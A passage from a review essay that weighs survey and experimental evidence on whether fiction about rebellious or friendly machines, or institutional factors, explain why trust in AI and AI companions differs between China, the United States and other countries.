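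Translation is the easiest problem to deal with. Chinese has more than one word for trust, including *xinren*, which suggests relying on someone, and *xiangxin*, which is closer to believing. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator put the questions into each language and another put them back into English. This catches wrong words but may miss a word that is slightly more positive than the original. They also asked about relying on an AI system's output, which doesn't depend on the word "trust". On that question, China averaged 4.9 out of 7 and the United States 3.9. The difference was almost as large as on the full trust scale, where the averages were 5.0 and 3.8.

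These errors overlap, so adding them would exaggerate their effect. A gap of about 30 points is easier to defend than one of 55, and the true gap could be even smaller if caution has a large effect.

### Trusting countries that watch Hollywood films

American films have large audiences in much of Southeast Asia, but surveys in several countries there have found high trust in AI or excitement about it. In the Edelman survey that Axios reported, trust was slightly higher in Thailand (73%) than in China (72%), and higher still in Nigeria (76%) and India (77%). Ipsos found that 71% of people in Malaysia and 76% in Indonesia were excited about AI. If stories of rebellious machines did much to lower trust, people in these Southeast Asian countries should be wary too.

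Brazil is a weaker example because its gap with the United States varies between polls. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, almost the same share as in the United States. In Edelman's online poll, Brazilians were more than twice as likely as Americans to trust AI. Edelman warns that online samples are younger, richer and more urban in countries where fewer people use the internet, and 84% of Brazilians use it. The two polls also asked different questions, Pew about concern and Edelman about trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that 75% of Brazilians were worried about AI in 2024, up from about half in 2022.

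Indonesia is a better one. Pew also interviewed people face to face there, and 32% were mainly concerned about AI, well below the American figure. But only 14% were mainly excited, and 49% were equally concerned and excited. Indonesians, too, were therefore less enthusiastic in this survey than in online polls.

A defender of the story-based view could reply that hopes of getting richer outweigh the influence of films in developing countries. Figures from Gillespie and colleagues allow a rough check. In their study, 57% of people in emerging economies, including China, were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. That 18-point difference is two-thirds of the gap between China and the United States. China is 11 points above its group's average and the United States is 2 points above its own, which leaves about 9 points for anything specific to the two countries. Part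 of the 18 points may be survey error, because samples from emerging economies tend to contain too many graduates.

Comparisons among rich countries also give little support to the story-based view. Japan, the home of Astro Boy, was one of the two least trusting of the 47 countries, with no more than 28% of people willing to trust AI. None of these surveys recorded which films people watched, so they cannot rule out a modest effect of fiction within a country.

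The institutional view explains the difference better, but some of its three parts explain more than others. Chinese-style official promotion cannot explain high trust in India, Nigeria and Thailand, which have very different governments and media. Practical benefit could explain it. Among Americans who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas, 58% trusted AI, compared with 21% of those who had noticed no effect, although the trust may have come first. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, which covers all 47 countries, confidence in the rules and organisations that govern AI was the strongest predictor of trust, ahead of expected benefits.

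The surveys partly support critics who think the contrast is overdrawn. Much of the gap between China and the West reflects a broader difference between emerging and advanced economies, and Germans and Americans differ more in Pew's results than a common Western culture would suggest. But the critics' main argument is about fiction, and even if Chinese and Western stories turned out to be identical, something else would have to explain a gap of roughly 30 points in trust.

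Edelman also asked what would make people more enthusiastic about generative AI. Of 13 suggestions, Americans were least likely to choose hearing fewer media stories about "AI nightmare scenarios" (38%) and most likely to choose evidence that AI was good for the country (64%). In China, where trust is high, 62% said that fewer such stories would help. These answers may not show how much the stories matter, because people are often poor judges of what influences them.

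The story-based view implies that China and the United States should differ most over machines escaping human control, but the surveys' main questions do not cover that fear. Of the seven pairs of predictions Edelman offered, the two countries differed most over whether AI would lift people out of poverty and whether it would reduce political division, neither of which has much to do with rebellious machines. A pollster could test this cheaply by adding a pair about whether machines will stay under human control.

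## Whether films and frames change what people think of AI

The international surveys did not record which films people had watched, so they cannot test the story-based view directly. Studies within single countries come closer. Some researchers have shown people a sentence, a picture or a whole film and then asked what they thought of AI. Others have asked people what they watch and compared science fiction fans' opinions of AI with everyone else's.

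Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. If researchers randomly choose who sees a picture of the Terminator, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and interest in technology, so any difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from the picture.

### Sentences, pictures and a label

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020 that combined written frames with images from films. All 1,936 participants, a representative sample of American adults, read a short definition of AI. Some also read a hopeful sentence about how AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read an alarming one about how AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both sentences or neither.

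The researchers separately assigned participants at random to one of four groups. One group saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, another saw two real household robots, and a third saw film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series). The fourth saw no pictures. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on it and banning it. The researchers averaged the answers into a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

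Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one, a small difference of 0.17 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no extra sentence. The pictures alone, including one of a Terminator, made no reliable difference either.

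Words and pictures affected support more when they matched. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the alarming sentence and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that matching sentences helped people decide what the pictures implied. But the gap of 0.48 points probably overstates the effect. With 16 groups of about 120 people each, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest groups about 0.3 points apart.

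The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the label "killer robots", which campaigners use for weapons that select their own targets, increases opposition to those weapons. Carpenter's earlier survey had found that support for a campaign to ban them was the same whether or not the question used the label. In the later experiment, which they summarise in Good Authority, the label again did not increase opposition among a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Half the sample gave their views on the weapons after answering questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half gave their views first. Reminding people of the films first made no significant difference to the sample as a whole.

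People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. Viewers weren't randomly assigned to watch science fiction, so their greater opposition could have other causes. But the order of the questions was random, which makes it more likely that being reminded of the films affected their answers. The finding still calls for caution, because researchers who find nothing in a whole sample and then look at smaller groups are more likely to find something by chance. Young and Carpenter also don't give the size of the effect in their summary.

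When respondents explained their fears of autonomous weapons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for keeping humans in charge of decisions to kill. Autonomous weapons are also an imperfect test of the rebel frame, because people may be frightened by a drone that obediently kills exactly the people its general wants dead.

### Eighty-nine minutes with a friendly robot

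A picture on a screen is a poor substitute for a film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues invited students to watch a whole film. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia gets a robot carer and has it help him with burglaries. Another 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of about the same length with no robots, in which journalists investigate a man who says he can travel in time.

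Afterwards, the students who had watched *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher on a five-point measure of how clearly they understood what a care robot was for, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot, for themselves or for relatives, was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 after two weeks, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so few students, the true effect on willingness straight after the film could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

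Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. This is a mediation analysis in which the researchers controlled only the film. The last two steps are also nearly the same question, since a student who says that care robots fit her principles will naturally say that she would use one. Even the gain in clarity is less impressive than it sounds, because students were asked whether they could name several chores for a care robot, and one group had just watched a robot do them for an hour and a half.

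The study found no evidence that absorption makes a film more persuasive. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed did not respond differently to the robot. Appel and colleagues mention other experiments in which stories did have some effect. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than did people who read a leaflet about it. In another, readers used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less than on information from an everyday story. Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fiction made little difference, so a strange setting may make readers warier than a label does.

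None of these experiments showed participants a whole film about a rebellious machine. Appel and colleagues accept that a story in which technology punishes human pride might have had a more negative effect. The *Robot & Frank* experiment tested the loyal companion frame, and its results are weak evidence against the claim that gentle robots on screen make people want robots at home.

### What a longer text can do

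Because a single sentence is a weak treatment, a team of American researchers used mock news articles of just over 400 words in a May 2024 experiment. They randomly assigned about 3,000 people to read a definition of AI alone, or the definition followed by an article on either the benefits or the risks. Both articles covered the same topics, such as education. In the article on benefits, AI would make it possible to suit teaching to each child, while in the article on risks, pupils might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

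These articles had much larger effects. The hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the alarming one lowered them by 0.80. The alarming article increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the hopeful one did not reduce it.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers asked about topics the articles had just discussed, so some readers may have repeated what they had read. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to skip, so the remaining article readers were probably more patient than the people in that group.

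Even if the effects are real, they fit the institutional view better than the story-based view. The alarming article was mainly about errors, surveillance and schools, the sort of problems newspapers report, and it did not tell a story.

Some researchers are more confident that fiction does harm. In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reviewed nine studies from 2011 to 2023 and concluded that hostile portrayals significantly increase fear of AI and hold back its acceptance. The sample is small, and their selection criteria favoured this conclusion. They searched for phrases such as "effects of derogatory stereotypes" and included only studies that examined the influence of negative stereotypes, so an experiment with a friendly robot would not have qualified.

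Fiction can also change opinions other than the ones people expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce trust in politics. The experiments were about dystopias in general, not AI, but a film like *The Matrix* might similarly increase viewers' sympathy for armed rebels without changing their opinion of machines.

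### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Surveys of viewing habits cover years of exposure, which an experiment cannot. The most informative is *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), for which researchers re-interviewed 1,205 participants from Bingaman and colleagues' experiment about six months later, in September and October 2020. Because the two studies share participants, they are not fully independent evidence.

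In March, people who often watched science fiction were no less supportive of AI than people who rarely did, once the researchers adjusted for education, politics, religion and similar differences. The frequent viewers had not become less supportive by the autumn either. For each step up in viewing, on a range from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, support rose by an estimated 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4, give or take 0.06. Even at the low end of that estimate, six months of almost daily science fiction would lower support by only about 0.1 points. Technology news had a clearer association with support. People who followed it nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive, relative to those who seldom did.

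Brewer and colleagues also found that the effect of science fiction may depend on whether people follow technology news and how often they discuss technology with others. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive of AI than people who never watched it (2.89 against 2.30). Fans who often discussed technology with friends or family were much less supportive than fans who never discussed it (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suspect that people find menacing machines more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. This is plausible, but the three combinations they tested explained less than 1% of the variation in people's autumn opinions.

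A link between viewing and opinion would not show which came first. If a survey found that science fiction fans liked AI more than other people did, watching the films could have improved their opinion of AI, or people who already liked technology could have chosen films about it.

If a survey finds no link between watching science fiction and opinions of AI, the films may still have changed minds. AI enthusiasts might watch the most science fiction and become slightly warier with each film, which could leave them with the same opinion of AI as people who aren't fans. Interviewing the same people twice helps, because researchers can account for each person's starting opinion. It doesn't solve the problem completely, since enthusiasts may warm to AI faster than other people for reasons unrelated to films, such as a job in software.

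Researchers have linked viewing habits to both opposition to AI and support for it. In Young and Carpenter's sample, heavy viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans for *Artists or art thieves?* and found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators. The same person could hold both views, which a single scale from love to fear of AI would not capture.

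The survey most favourable to the story-based view is *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), which covered 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. People who thought that films, television and games portrayed AI realistically tended to see real AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot, more than as a threat to jobs or a tool of surveillance. Their ideas of AI resembled the ones on screen. But calling a film realistic already expresses an opinion about AI. Someone who expects robots to revolt will find *The Terminator* more realistic than someone who doesn't, whichever belief came first. Most respondents were optimistic about AI's future.

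People's opinions of AI differ more by whether they use it than by whether they watch films about it. In a 2020 University of Delaware survey, 63% of Americans who used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa supported the development of AI, compared with 51% of those who did not. People who like technology are also more likely to buy a smart speaker, so this comparison has the same weakness as the viewing surveys.

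### What people picture when they think of AI

Few Americans mention killer robots when they describe AI in their own words, which suggests that films have not made this their main image of AI. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked all 1,936 of their respondents for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Almost half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. Several named friendlier characters, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*.

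Some respondents took their examples from films, but people who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others. People who mentioned dangers of any kind were less supportive, but frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention dangers.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected almost 12,000 metaphors. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), they used software and their own judgement to sort the answers into 20 common types.

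| Metaphor | Share of answers | What people had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | A mind that can reason |
| Search engine | 9% | Something that finds answers online |
| Assistant | 8% | An employee who gets tasks done, with some mistakes |
| Robot | 8% | A thinking machine, sometimes the Terminator |
| Friend | 2% | A companion, more or less reliable |
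| God | 1% | An all-knowing presence |
| Thief | 0.5% | Something that takes people's work |

Over this period, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34%, and the metaphors became 41% warmer on a measure that scores words for friendliness. People compared AI more often to friends, teachers and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The loyal companion frame was therefore spreading in a country whose stories are supposed to favor rebellious AI, although comparisons with robots also became more common.

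Cheng and colleagues asked people for a metaphor for how AI works, which may have kept some fears out of the answers. Someone can think a chatbot works like a calculator and still worry about where the technology is heading. In Gillespie and colleagues' surveys, Americans became more worried about AI between 2022 and 2024, so the warmer metaphors were not a sign that people worried less.

Interviews can separate what people imagine from what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen. No well-known Hungarian robot stories came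 up in the interviews, and the students' examples were overwhelmingly Western.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt, though only 15 said they liked it. They used it mainly to describe bad futures. About a third used a film as shorthand and expected the interviewer to understand, as in one student's answer, "Like the Matrix!" Students found good futures harder to describe. They talked about better health care or robots that would wash the dishes, and often described something much like the present with more capable household machines.

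Few of the students expected the disasters they described. The student who first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* said on reflection that things would not turn out that way. Most thought films exaggerated something partly true, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. Some had even become more positive about AI in reaction to the gloom. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film, a risk that the story-based view overlooks.

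By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar products, and they relied less on films when they talked about the future. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Vicsek and Pinter cannot be sure that personal use caused the shift, because they interviewed different students in each round and more than chatbots had changed in the three years between them. But the shift fits the institutional view and Green and Appel's suggestion that stories persuade less when they contradict people's own experience.

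### The largest shifts and the gap between countries

The table compares the experimental effects with the difference between China and the United States, to help judge whether frames could matter on a national scale. The studies used different scales, so the table gives each difference as a share of the scale's full range.

| Comparison | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, willingness to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | 1.2 points, from 1 to 7 | 20% |
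| Hopeful and alarming articles, expected impact of AI | 1.2 points, from 1 to 7 | 20% |
| Hopeful sentence with voice assistants, and alarming sentence with film villains, support for AI (Bingaman and colleagues) | 0.48 points, from 0 to 4 | 12% |
| Hopeful and alarming sentences, support for AI (Bingaman and colleagues) | 0.18 points, from 0 to 4 | 4.5% |
| *Robot & Frank* and a film without robots, willingness to use a care robot (Appel and colleagues) | 0.16 points, from 1 to 5 | 4% (not significant) |

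The largest shift came from the articles and was as big as the gap between the countries. The largest shift involving film images was 60% as big, and the sentences alone produced a little over a fifth of it.

These comparisons rest on the generous assumptions that trust in AI, support for it and expectations about it are interchangeable, and that an effect measured within minutes lasts for years. They also assume that Americans meet only the alarming message and people in China only the hopeful one, when people in both countries meet both. Suppose again that 70% of Americans and 40% of people in China grew up mainly on stories of rebellious machines. The difference between the countries would then be only 30% of the difference between the two experimental groups. Frames as strong as the sentences with matching pictures would account for about 5 points of Gillespie and colleagues' 27-point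 gap in trust, and frames as strong as the articles for about 8.

A further assumption is that people in China react to frames as Americans do, but there is little evidence for this. All the studies of fiction discussed above come from the United States and Europe, so they don't directly test whether friendly robots on screen made Chinese audiences more trusting. The Chinese survey that van Noort cites compared social media, television and newspapers.

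*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that tested social media posts rather than films. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds reading a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about a danger of AI. The posts appeared to come from scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading. Zhang has published the raw data, but the accompanying description gives no results.

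### A lifetime of stories

The table also leaves out repetition. A defender of the story-based view could argue, in line with cultivation theory, that nobody learns to fear robots from one picture. Bingaman and colleagues themselves say that repeated exposure to stronger messages might have had more effect than their single sentences.

How much repetition adds depends on how fast each film's effect fades, so a small effect that lasts can matter more than a large one that fades quickly. A hypothetical viewer watches one film about a rebellious machine every month, and each film lowers her opinion of AI by one point on a 100-point scale. If half of the effect wears off before the next film, the total drop never exceeds two points, however many years she keeps watching. If 95% survives each month, the total drop builds up towards 20 points, which is as large as the gap between China and the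 United States in the table.

Some evidence suggests that stories can have lasting effects. Appel and colleagues cite earlier research in which the influence of fiction remained stable or even grew over time, and the students in their own study still had a clearer idea of care robots after two weeks. But the students' willingness to use a robot had barely changed in the first place, so the follow-up could reveal little about whether such a change lasts. For films about rebellious machines, it is unknown how much of the effect lasts from one month to the next.

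If the effects of exposure build up, people who have watched science fiction for years should view AI differently from people who avoid it. Brewer and colleagues found no such difference in general support for AI. Young and Carpenter found lower support for autonomous weapons, but only among the keenest fans, who are too few to lower a national average by much.

People who think films shape views of AI can still make a good argument that nobody really avoids these stories, because jokes, memes and headlines spread them to people who never watch the films. One Hungarian student told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If everyone in a town smoked, a doctor who compared its residents would never discover that smoking causes cancer, because there would be no non-smokers among them. Surveys within the United States could similarly miss an effect that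 reaches all Americans equally.

To measure the effect of films that a whole country shares, researchers would have to compare it with other countries. Audiences in Indonesia and Malaysia also watch Hollywood films, yet people there are excited about AI, which counts against a strong effect. Films that Americans have shared for decades also can't easily explain why their metaphors for AI became so much warmer in 16 months.

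## Why people in China may accept AI companions more readily

Besides explaining fear of rebellious machines, the story-based view holds that people in China have learned to welcome machines as company. Culture could matter more for companion chatbots (conversational AI products designed for friendship, romance or emotional support) than for uses such as finding a route home, because talking to a companion requires treating a machine a little like a person. When Cave and colleagues asked people in Britain about a perfect AI friend, many disliked the idea.

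### Old spirits and everyday robots

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) attributes Asian acceptance of machines to religion and exposure. Animism may once have been widespread in both East and West. Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's largest religion, kept the idea that people share the world with spirits, while Western traditions came to set humans apart, much as Rees describes. People raised in the Western tradition may therefore see a clever machine as an outsider. One Japanese method of tidying recommends greeting the house on coming home, and people who do this have less reason to feel awkward about greeting a robot.

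Exposure comes through the media and daily life. The media part of the theory is close to the story-based view. Yam and colleagues contrast *The Terminator* with Astro Boy and with Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a Japanese family and gets their son out of trouble. But they think animist beliefs and the Japanese government's promotion of robots probably encouraged these friendly portrayals. If so, fiction passes on attitudes that began elsewhere. On daily life, they cite studies in which Japanese students who had seen a real robot, and people who had interacted with the robot dog Aibo, had less negative attitudes to robots than others did.

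Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of these mechanisms are untested, and the studies they review conflict. In one, Chinese and Korean participants liked and trusted social robots more than Germans did. In others, Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots, and Japanese and European participants were about equally afraid of them. The theory also relies heavily on Japanese examples. Hardly anyone in China practises Shinto, so for the theory to apply there, Buddhism, Daoism or folk religion would need to have the same effect.

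### Who expects to enjoy talking to a chatbot

*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, reports two studies. Setionago (2025) describes them in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. In one, 675 university students in Canada, of East Asian or European descent, said how much they would expect to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot and how they would feel if someone else formed a social connection with one. Students of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable about other people's connections with chatbots than students of European descent were. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy a conversation more than those born there.

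The comparison by birthplace is useful because both groups have East Asian ancestry and now live under the same government. Where the students grew up seems to matter, but the reason could be religion, *Doraemon* or a childhood spent watching adults pay for everything by phone. Some students may also have kept their old sources of news, such as Weibo for those from China.

In the other study, Folk and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data from 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese participants were more positive about conversations with chatbots than Americans were. Yet Japan was one of the two countries where people were least willing to trust AI in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, so people can apparently be open to a chatbot's company without trusting AI much.

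These results fit the story-based view, but Folk and colleagues did not measure which stories people had read or watched. They measured anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. Chinese participants anthropomorphised technology the most, followed by Japanese participants and then Americans. Folk and colleagues think this is consistent with the animist roots of Eastern religions. If old beliefs were the main cause, though, Japan should probably rank first. More than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, according to Yam and colleagues, while China's government spent decades campaigning against superstition. Exposure to technology did not fully explain the differences in attitudes either.

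Folk and colleagues see anthropomorphism as a key reason for the cultural difference, but a mediation analysis alone cannot establish this. Suppose Chinese participants rate a chat with a bot one point higher than Americans do, but only 0.6 points higher among people who anthropomorphise technology equally. Anthropomorphism would then account statistically for the other 0.4 points. The same figures would appear if enjoying chatbots led people to see them as more human, or if some people chose high scores on every question, as some of Edelman's Chinese respondents seem to have done. Even if anthropomorphism does make people like chatbots, the analysis cannot show whether it came from household shrines, robot cartoons or smartphones.

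*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, including Japan and the United States but not China. Some participants talked to a chatbot with a human name, a warm manner and varying response times, and others to a plain, factual one. The humanlike version scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike. But a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another, so making a chatbot seem more human does not reliably make people trust it.

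The same researchers also had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it 4.0 out of 5 on average for how humanlike it seemed, compared with 3.3 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. As with trust in AI, the divide was between emerging and rich economies, with Japan and South Korea grouped with the West. China may well resemble the emerging economies here too, since *Imagining Others’ Minds*, a paper on children's role play, cites a study in which adults in China and India anthropomorphised more than Americans did.

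People's own explanations also give animism little support. Three-quarters of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly. But when they described what made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and fewer than 0.5% a soul.

### Connection, control and mixed feelings

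*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on how people see themselves, rather than on spirits or films. Psychologists have found that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to other people and the world around them. Ge and colleagues asked European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people to imagine their ideal AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it. They were also more willing than European Americans to let AI have autonomy, spontaneity and emotions, and to let it need care from people.

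African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups. African Americans and European Americans live under the same national government and can watch the same films, so government and film cannot easily explain why their answers differed.

The Chinese respondents' ideal AI has its own feelings and initiative, unlike Iron Egg, the robot that follows whatever instructions people give it. Such an AI is more like a friend than a servant, but it is also harder to control. People who want one as a companion accept some of the independence that makes machines frightening in rebel stories.

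Americans may have mixed feelings about robots rather than simply disliking them. In *Robots are friends as well as foes*, Dang and Liu (2021) varied a robot's mental abilities and measured separately how much American and Chinese participants saw it as an ally and as an enemy. Robots with greater mental abilities aroused more mixed feelings, and Americans had more mixed feelings than Chinese participants did. Someone who loves R2-D2 and fears Skynet might feel this way, so the finding fits a culture with stories of both loyal and rebellious robots better than one with only stories of revolt.

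Social media posts give some idea of how people use chatbots when no researcher is asking. In *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed about 754,000 American Twitter posts and 199,000 Weibo posts about chatbots and voice assistants, posted from July 2017 to January 2023. Software sorted many of them by topic.

| Topic | Weibo | Twitter |
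|---|---|---|
| Social interaction, such as joking or flirting with an assistant | 16.8% | 3.7% |
| Tasks, such as setting an alarm | 10.9% | 44.2% |
| Users' experiences and opinions | 34.3% | 17.3% |
| Popular culture | 4.6% | 0.04% |
| Legal and ethical issues, including AI rebellion | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Politics | 0% | 2.2% |

Weibo users often chatted for fun even with Siri, which Apple designed mainly for errands. They also connected assistants with popular culture far more often than Twitter users did, though not only with Chinese stories. One example was about the virtual girlfriend in a *Blade Runner* film. The legal and ethical category, which included both privacy and machines turning on their owners, was small on both platforms but larger on Weibo, whereas the story-based view implies that it should be larger on Twitter.

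The Weibo posts were more positive in tone, scoring 0.27 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.02 for the Twitter posts. Yet Liu and colleagues also found that Americans associated chatbots more strongly with warmth and competence. They suggest that Americans may be uneasy with machines that seem too human. The measure may also be unreliable, because chatbots in general scored 1.23 for competence on Twitter while every separate type of product scored below zero. The comparison of companion chatbots is even weaker, because it covers only Replika in the United States and Microsoft's XiaoIce in China. Censorship may also have made Weibo look more positive, and could explain why no political topics appeared there.

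### Cameras that nobody befriends

Chinese respondents are also more accepting of AI that isn't a companion. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, surveyed 601 people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance. The first used ordinary cameras with human operators. In the second, AI identified accidents and violations. The third also showed offenders' faces, names and identity numbers on roadside screens, much as some Chinese cities have done with jaywalkers. The table gives average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

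| Kind of surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| Cameras with AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Cameras with AI and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in China, the United States and Europe accepted ordinary cameras about equally, so it is unlikely that Chinese respondents just gave everything a high score. Adding AI lowered acceptance by more than a point in the United States and by almost a point in Europe, but barely changed it in China.

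A liking for companions cannot explain these answers, because a traffic camera is not a companion. General optimism about technology does not fit well either. Optimists would expect the AI system to be better, but Chinese respondents rated it as no more capable than the ordinary one. They were more untroubled by the AI than excited about it.

Trust in the state is a better explanation, but people who trust the authorities should also be happier with ordinary cameras, and Chinese respondents were not. Trust may matter more as a system becomes more powerful. An operator watching 20 screens will miss most jaywalkers, while software can identify them all. The results fit this idea, since the gap between China and the United States grew from 1.3 points with AI to 1.6 with public shaming. However, familiarity would produce much the same pattern, because people in China have seen more of these systems.

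Yam and colleagues predicted that people in the East would accept surveillance robots more readily because Western cultures value privacy more. They also predicted that Asians might reject robot carers in nursing homes because of Confucian ideas of filial piety. If both predictions are right, acceptance depends on the job a machine does rather than on a general fondness for machines.

Wang and colleagues mention stories of AI rebellion as a possible reason for Western scepticism, but they did not test this explanation. Their questions about risk covered data breaches, errors and misuse, all of which can happen with an obedient machine. They also recruited people partly through personal contacts and did not record education, so the samples may not represent the three populations.

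### A study that could separate the explanations

None of these studies measured fiction, religion, trust in government and use of AI in the same people. A better study could measure all four in about 1,000 adults each in mainland China, Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia and the United States. With 100 people per country, as in most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country sample, an average on a five-point scale has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. With 1,000, the margin is less than a tenth of a point.

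Participants would use the same companion chatbot, in their own language, for a month. The main outcome would be whether they kept talking to it after the researchers stopped paying them, since people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy. They would also rate ordinary traffic cameras, AI traffic cameras and a new technology without AI, such as a faster train.

| Explanation | What to measure | What it predicts |
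|---|---|---|
| Stories | Films, series, comics and games seen in childhood and since, with loyal and rebellious machines counted separately | In every country, people who grew up with loyal machines keep using the chatbot more |
| Animism | Belief in spirits in rivers, shrines or old objects, with no mention of technology | Believers keep using the chatbot more but are no keener on AI cameras |
| Official promotion and news | Trust in government and main sources of news | People on the mainland accept AI much more than people in Taiwan do, especially if they trust the government |
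| Daily use | Records of which AI products people use and how well they work | Acceptance rises during the month wherever the chatbot proves useful |
| General optimism | Opinions of technologies without AI | People who welcome the faster train also welcome the chatbot and the AI cameras |

Critics who think the contrast between China and the West is overdrawn would expect people within each country to differ much more than the national averages do, and Chinese and American participants to have seen many of the same fictional robots. To check people's memories, researchers could add a few invented titles to the list of films they ask about and see who claims to have watched them.

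Two parts of the study should use random assignment. A month before the chatbot arrives, one group would watch a series about a loyal machine, another would watch the same plot with a treacherous machine, and a third would watch a series without machines. If stories matter, the groups should still differ when participants decide whether to keep using the chatbot. Researchers could also vary whether a public body or a private company runs the chatbot and stores the conversations, and truthfully tell participants which one does. If trust in the state explains Chinese acceptance, people on the mainland should confide more in the public version, and the difference should be largest among those who trust the government most.

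Comparing siblings who emigrated from China at different ages comes close to an experiment that randomly assigns where children grow up. Suppose a girl left Nanjing for Toronto at 15 and her brother left at three. They have the same parents and probably learned the same religious habits at home, but she grew up with Chinese television, schools and phone apps, while he grew up with Canadian ones. If beliefs passed down in the family explain why people accept AI companions, the siblings should be about equally comfortable with them. If stories, official promotion or daily use explain it, the sister should be more comfortable.

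## Which AI rules the public supports

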